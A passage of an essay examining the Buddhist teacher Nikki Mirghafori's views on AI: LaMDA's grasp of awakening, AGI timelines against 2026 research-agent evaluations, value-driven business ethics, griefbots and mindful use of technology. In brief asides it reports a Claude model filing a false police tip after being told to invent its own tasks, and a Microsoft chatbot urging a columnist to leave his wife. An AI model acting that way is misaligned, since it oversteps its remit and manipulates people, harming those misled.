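Mirghafori also found a mistake in LaMDA's claim that awakened people can return to the ordinary state to help others "and then go back into enlightenment". Awakening changes a person's whole perspective, she explained, and "you don't toggle back and forth" between helping people and resting in "enlightened semiretirement".

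The correction is sound, and LaMDA's own words support it, since a person can't go back into something that can never go away. But a human student who took the monk's question literally might make the same mistake, because the monk had already mentioned a return. Theravada texts even describe a meditative attainment called fruition, which awakened people can enter and leave without undoing their awakening. A beginner could easily confuse fruition with awakening, and that wouldn't show that the beginner had no mind.

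A single error therefore can't show that LaMDA understood nothing. A better test would be whether, when corrected, it could explain what was wrong with its answer and then avoid the same confusion in a case worded differently. Zen teachers question students face to face partly because a student can memorise a good answer. Lemoine asked follow-up questions, and LaMDA's answers to them were better than its first attempt, but he didn't ask about the contradiction.

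In any case Mirghafori's argument doesn't really need the error. She had already put the good parts of the answer down to parroting, and presumably she would have said the same of a flawless one. What supports her is the explanation that LaMDA learned from Buddhist books. People learn Buddhism from books as well, so she needs a further difference, and the obvious one is that a practitioner can compare the books with experience. That takes her back to consciousness. (A real parrot, incidentally, is conscious. The comparison is about understanding.)

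Words can also be worth reading when their source understands nothing. Bill Duane, a former Google engineer, told Nervig that he teared up at a set of Buddhist vows that the language model GPT-3 wrote for bioengineers, though he called it a device "with no understanding of what it was saying". *The Xeno Sutra* (2025) similarly argues that the meaning of an AI-generated "sacred" text comes partly from the people who interpret it. On that view, a reader could find value in what LaMDA said about the broken mirror without accepting Lemoine's conclusion.

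### A search engine that proves theorems

Mirghafori also described these systems as "a very smart search engine" to caution people against treating them as godlike. That caution was reasonable in 2023, but the description no longer fits what the systems can do.

Unlike a search engine, which finds what somebody has already written, AI systems have solved problems that had no published solutions. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Three former medallists graded its proofs, and its score would have earned a contestant a gold medal. Those problems were new, although the people who set them knew the answers. In 2026 AI systems proved results that had been open problems for mathematicians.

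Her later wording is more accurate. In the 2024 podcast with Fernandez, she said that ChatGPT does pattern recognition and is "generating a new pattern" within its domain, which at least allows for something new. She added that "It's not learning", although users who give it examples feel that it is. She was right in the sense that a conversation doesn't alter the model's stored numbers. But researchers call it "in-context learning" when a model picks up a task from examples in the conversation, and she doesn't discuss that sense of the word in Return on Intelligence's transcript.

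None of these proofs is evidence of consciousness. In 2024, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, wrote its solutions to Olympiad problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Lean tests whether each step follows from the ones before. The same steps would pass whether a person or a program wrote them, so the proof is equally good whether or not its author felt anything. Consciousness doesn't require mathematical skill either, since most conscious creatures have none.

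The results are harder to reconcile with her statement in the 2019 essay that "There is no real intelligence" in computer programs. She rejected both parts of strong AI there, thinking as well as consciousness. If thinking means solving problems that nobody has solved before, machines now think. She can keep her position by agreeing with Searle that real intelligence requires a conscious mind behind the behaviour, but then people can't use her denial of intelligence to predict which problems a machine will be able to solve.

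## Fear of general AI, values at work and grief, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 Mirghafori tried to reduce the fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on two podcasts about how AI would affect people's lives and work. Roger Walsh and John Dupuy recorded the first for Deep Transformation on 29 January. The second was her May conversation with Rich Fernandez. Its machine-made transcript garbles some words ("narrow AI" often becomes "an AI"), but her argument is easy to follow.

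### Why she told people not to fear AGI

Mirghafori told Fernandez that every existing AI system was narrow, even ChatGPT. The companies that adopt ChatGPT choose what field it will work in, such as law, and how it should behave there, though it may seem able to do anything. She said that AGI was only a hypothesis, that many scientists thought it impossible, and that even those who thought it was around the corner meant "ten, 20 years away at least".

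She said openly that she was trying to calm people down. She wanted them to worry about narrow AI instead, and according to Return on Intelligence's transcript she had plenty for them to worry about:

- The recording that someone needs in order to fake a person's voice had become "scary short".
- Image recognition trained on too few skin tones had failed to find darker faces at all.
- Programs that screen résumés could repeat employers' prejudices against women or people with ethnic names.
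- Companies might store personal data carelessly or sell it.
- Nobody could explain how some neural networks reached their decisions.

She recommended the AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that the White House published in 2022. She also said the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li shared her priorities. She said people should still be concerned about AGI in the long term and "keep an eye out".

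### The forecasts in late 2026

Her description of the believers was already out of date when she gave it. In October 2023 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said it might take five years if AGI was defined as passing human tests.

Whether AGI has since arrived depends on the definition, and Mirghafori's is usable. In her example, a vision system takes up speech recognition by itself. To do that, it has to choose a new task and learn it on its own, from finding the data to training itself.

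AI systems now do much of that work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight machine learning research problems, in areas including training data selection and language model training. Each model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limit on computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The efficiency estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37), and the problems were ones that give quick feedback.

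Agents do less well on the tasks of a real laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the results were uneven, as the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

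METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours for the best public models. Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than these tasks. He finds that extrapolating from METR's results at an 80% success rate gives task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data. His objection is a good reason not to equate the 27 hours with 27 hours of someone's job, but the internal figures are rising too.

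Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of a researcher's taste, but they didn't test it because they fixed the problems in advance. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from 6 September with the same main title, OpenAI announced that it had its "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities there, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

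The most relevant test of Mirghafori's criterion came when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. This requires a model to decide what the task is and what counts as doing it well, decisions that she said people make for narrow systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

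By her own standard, she was right that AGI did not exist in 2024, and it probably doesn't exist now. But "Ten, 20 years away at least" looks much too confident, because "at least" rules out anything sooner. Of the work in her example, finding data and training models is largely routine for AI less than three years later, and AI is getting better at choosing tasks. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

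The standard is also flawed because an accountant who does only what the boss asks is not a narrow intelligence. She could find other things to do if the boss let her. The standard should be whether a system *can* set itself a new task, even if people may prefer that it doesn't. In the case of the false police tip in Philadelphia, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up its own tasks. It reported a murder witness, a task no one had defined, though nobody would call that general intelligence.

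The claim in the January podcast's notes that AI's capacity to improve itself "does not exist now—and may never exist" has held up less well. Newsroom America reports that METR published a study in November 2026 suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. AI now does part of the work of building better AI, though people still direct that research and no system is improving itself alone.

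She was more careful about creativity. She told Fernandez that ChatGPT helped people with a first draft, which they then had to edit because it lacked creativity and a nuanced way of seeing, though she allowed that this might change. It has changed in mathematics and experimental design, but METR found that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether present harms needed the forecast

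Mirghafori's case for dealing with present harms is as good as it was in 2024, because it never depended on her forecast. A woman whose application is rejected by a biased program loses the job whether AGI comes in 2028 or never. But Mirghafori used the forecast to decide how much less to worry about AGI, and there the date matters a great deal. It makes sense to put off preparing for something twenty years away, but much less sense if it might be three. Her reassurance also seems inconsistent with her teaching on death, in which she tells people never to assume that there will be time later.

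She made a better point when Fernandez suggested that AGI was the kind of AI that mattered for the future of work. "I'm going to disagree with you here," she said, and explained that narrow AI was enough to help people learn their jobs. Her point has held up well, but it also makes her reassurance less comforting, since narrow AI may also be enough to replace people in those jobs. When Fernandez brought up AI replacing journalists, Mirghafori answered that people were using these tools to accomplish more. She was describing what she saw, but she barely addressed how many journalists an editor would still hire.

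### "What are we optimizing for?"

Mirghafori's main ethical question, what a person or company is optimising for, comes from engineering. To train a recommendation system, an engineer picks something to maximise, such as the time people spend watching. The system gets better at that, and anything the engineer left out, such as viewers' sleep, doesn't count. Mirghafori asked Fernandez's listeners to look at their own decisions in the same way. A company that optimises only for shareholder returns will overlook the communities it harms, and a person who optimises for fame or money has a similarly narrow "Me, me, me" view.

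People who fear AGI ask much the same question. They worry that a very capable system will pursue a badly chosen goal and that nobody will be able to stop it. Her question therefore connects the two concerns she wanted her listeners to rank.

To take a wider view of a decision, she suggested imagining oneself on one's deathbed a week or a month from now, because people easily ignore a death that is decades away. The person then looks back and asks whether the decision was wise and kind, and whether it benefited others as well as themselves.

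A manager might have to choose between releasing a hiring program on time and delaying it to check how it treats women. If she imagined having a month to live, the release date would probably seem trivial. But this test only helps with problems she already knows about. If no one has told her that the program might be biased, she could imagine her death and still release it with a clear conscience. The answer also depends on what a person believes about AI, since an engineer who expects it to cure cancer might look back and wish she had hurried.

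Fernandez objected that investors reward growth "almost by any means necessary", so people who act on their values are working against their incentives. Mirghafori acknowledged the pressure but rejected the idea that the conflict has no solution. If that were true, she said, people could only sit and cross their arms, yet plenty of entrepreneurs do good work within the system. She described them as going with the stream but "a little against the stream", which resembles the scriptures' description of the Buddha's teaching as going against the stream. She added that endless growth doesn't satisfy people and leads to burnout.

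Her unnamed examples of good companies would show that people can resist the pressure, but not what happens when a careful company loses its customers to a careless one. In her 2019 essay she had asked for votes and technical standards, which bind competitors as well. With Fernandez she mentioned accountability but put most of her hope in leaders, who she said shape companies in their own image. She compared a well-trained leader to a pop-up doll that stands up again after being knocked over, with awareness of the body as the sand in its base. This is good advice for a difficult meeting, but it is less clear how it would help a leader deal with pressure over quarterly earnings.

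### Benevolent or compassionate

According to the notes to the January podcast, Mirghafori prefers the term "benevolent AI" to "compassionate AI". The notes give a timestamp for her explanation but don't include her reasons. In the May transcript, the term "benevolent AI" comes from Fernandez, and Mirghafori answers with her point about values without commenting on the term. She does seem to have adopted it. In 2024 both podcasts printed a biography describing her as an advocate for "ethical AI in our zeitgeist", and by July 2025 her biography in Lion's Roar had replaced "ethical AI" with "benevolent AI" in that phrase.

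A likely reason is that Buddhists understand compassion as a response to suffering, and she doubts that a machine can feel anything. In *What AI Can't Know*, published in Lion's Roar, Crockett makes the related argument that compassion cannot be programmed because ethical wisdom is embodied and people pass it on in person.

"Benevolent" doesn't avoid the problem completely, because it means wishing well, and a program without feelings presumably wishes nothing. The word better describes the people who make and use the system. According to the same notes, she held in January that the ethics of AI depend on both designers and users. That improves on her 2017 remark that technology is "agnostic" and everything depends on its use.

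### Grief technology

In 2025 she connected her teaching on death with AI in a discussion of grief on the podcast of AI and Faith, an organisation she advises. She spoke with Pablo Ruz Salmones, who runs a software and AI consulting firm. The show notes for the undated episode list "griefbots", AI-generated afterlives, mind-uploading and digital immortality. According to the notes, she places these in a Buddhist framework of wisdom, compassion and impermanence, and asks how technology can "deepen or distort our mourning". The notes don't include her conclusions. Another blurb for the episode includes the question of whether technology can ease people's inner struggles or make them worse.

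A griefbot is a chatbot that imitates someone who has died. A developer gives a language model the person's old messages, and the model writes new ones in the same style. In 2020, a Canadian named Joshua Barbeau did this with messages from his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, and found comfort in the conversations. Photographs and letters may also comfort people, but they can't answer questions about recent events.

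Mirghafori's other interviews suggest some reasons for caution. The January 2024 notes record a discussion of people's natural tendency to project feelings onto AI, and a warning that "many people will be fooled". The discussion followed the case of a Microsoft chatbot that had urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. A widow who reads her husband's pet name for her has less reason to be sceptical than a columnist testing a chatbot. Mirghafori also teaches a daily reminder that one will be parted from everything dear, and a griefbot could make that truth easier to avoid. But Barbeau had already lived with his loss for eight years, so it would be odd to say he was avoiding it.

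Mind-uploading, the hypothetical copying of a mind into a computer, is harder for her. She has compared the self to lines of code and says that it has no fixed owner. An enthusiast might reply that nothing is lost, then, if the code runs on a different machine. She could answer that the copy would only simulate the person, which brings back her doubts about machine consciousness. Or she could say that impermanence applies to computers too, since an uploaded mind would keep changing and the company that stored it might go bankrupt.

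### The middle way at a keyboard

On 15 October 2025 she led *Interdependent Intelligence*, an hour-long online event for Tricycle. The questions in the announcement include what the middle way (the Buddha's path between indulgence and self-denial) is in using AI, how people can stay embodied in a disembodied world, and what agency means if everything is interdependent. Others are what people want to hand over to AI and whether they can do so "without giving up more than we bargained for".

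The announcement does not include her answers at the event, but Mirghafori (2025) had addressed several of the same questions eleven weeks earlier in *How to Practice Mindfulness in the Digital Age*. The article proposes "TechSati", or mindfulness of technology, from *sati*, the Pali word for mindfulness. She adapts a discourse in which the Buddha tells his students to know that they are walking when they walk, and adds, "when scrolling, scrolling is known". Her middle way is to use technology deliberately, without renouncing it.

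The method starts with the body. People tend to lose awareness of their bodies at a screen, so she tells them to feel their feet on the floor and their hands on the keyboard. They may then notice a clenched jaw and realize they are angry before they send an email. They can also notice whether what they are looking at feels pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, since people often scroll to find something pleasant or get away from something unpleasant. If in doubt, she advises leaving the screen for a while.

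She asks whether people rely on chatbots "to think for us—or to think with us". People think with a chatbot when they ask it for objections to their own plans and then weigh them, but not when they have it write a letter of condolence and send the letter unread. She also recommends prompting kindly, because the way people treat AI "can subtly train our minds". This is a more modest and more believable version of what she said about children and Alexa in 2017.

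The article assumes that someone is sitting at the keyboard, which is less and less true of AI agents. OpenAI's researchers often run several at once, and an agent may make hundreds of small decisions while its user is at lunch. A story that Mirghafori retells also leaves out delegation. Four people are told to kill a chicken. One does it, one refuses because somebody is watching, one because the chicken can see, and the last because "they can see themselves". Buddhist ethics does hold people responsible for a killing they order, but an agent's user may not know what she has ordered.

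Mirghafori does not seem to have spoken publicly about AI in 2026, so it is unclear whether she has revised her forecasts. She was not among the four speakers at Tricycle's online panel *Can AI Help Your Practice (And Should It)?* on 23 July 2026. One speaker, Ben Rubin, has built an AI guide that writes personal meditation plans from the work of living teachers. In January 2024, Mirghafori had hoped for a similar tool, an AI mentor that would help people be their best selves.

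### Her calm and other Buddhists' alarm

The Buddhism & AI Initiative, which organised that panel with Tricycle, had interviewed more than 100 teachers, technologists, monastics and others. Its summary, *What 100+ Buddhists Think About AI*, came out shortly before her October 2025 event. Nearly everyone was concerned, with feelings ranging "from cautious worry to deep alarm". The sample leaned towards English speakers and people already interested in technology, so it can't show what Buddhists in general think.

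The people interviewed named bias, misinformation, the capture of attention and the concentration of wealth as present harms, and Mirghafori has warned about all of them. Some were more pessimistic than she is about incentives. One non-profit leader said "The odds are stacked against us" because capitalist forces are so strong, which is close to the view she had rejected when Fernandez put it to her.

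The clearest difference is over AI that acts for itself. A Zen priest was "freaked out" by the thought of quasi-independent systems with their own agendas, and a neuroscientist who teaches meditation thought a gradual takeover likely. Mirghafori had used the same phrase for the fear she wanted to talk people out of.

Mirghafori had tried to calm people partly by telling them that AGI was far away, and that reason for calm is now weaker. But the January podcast also covered equanimity, which in Buddhism means staying steady whether the news is good or bad. A doctor can stay calm while telling a patient that an illness is serious. Mirghafori could likewise drop the "ten, 20 years" estimate and still teach people to stay calm.
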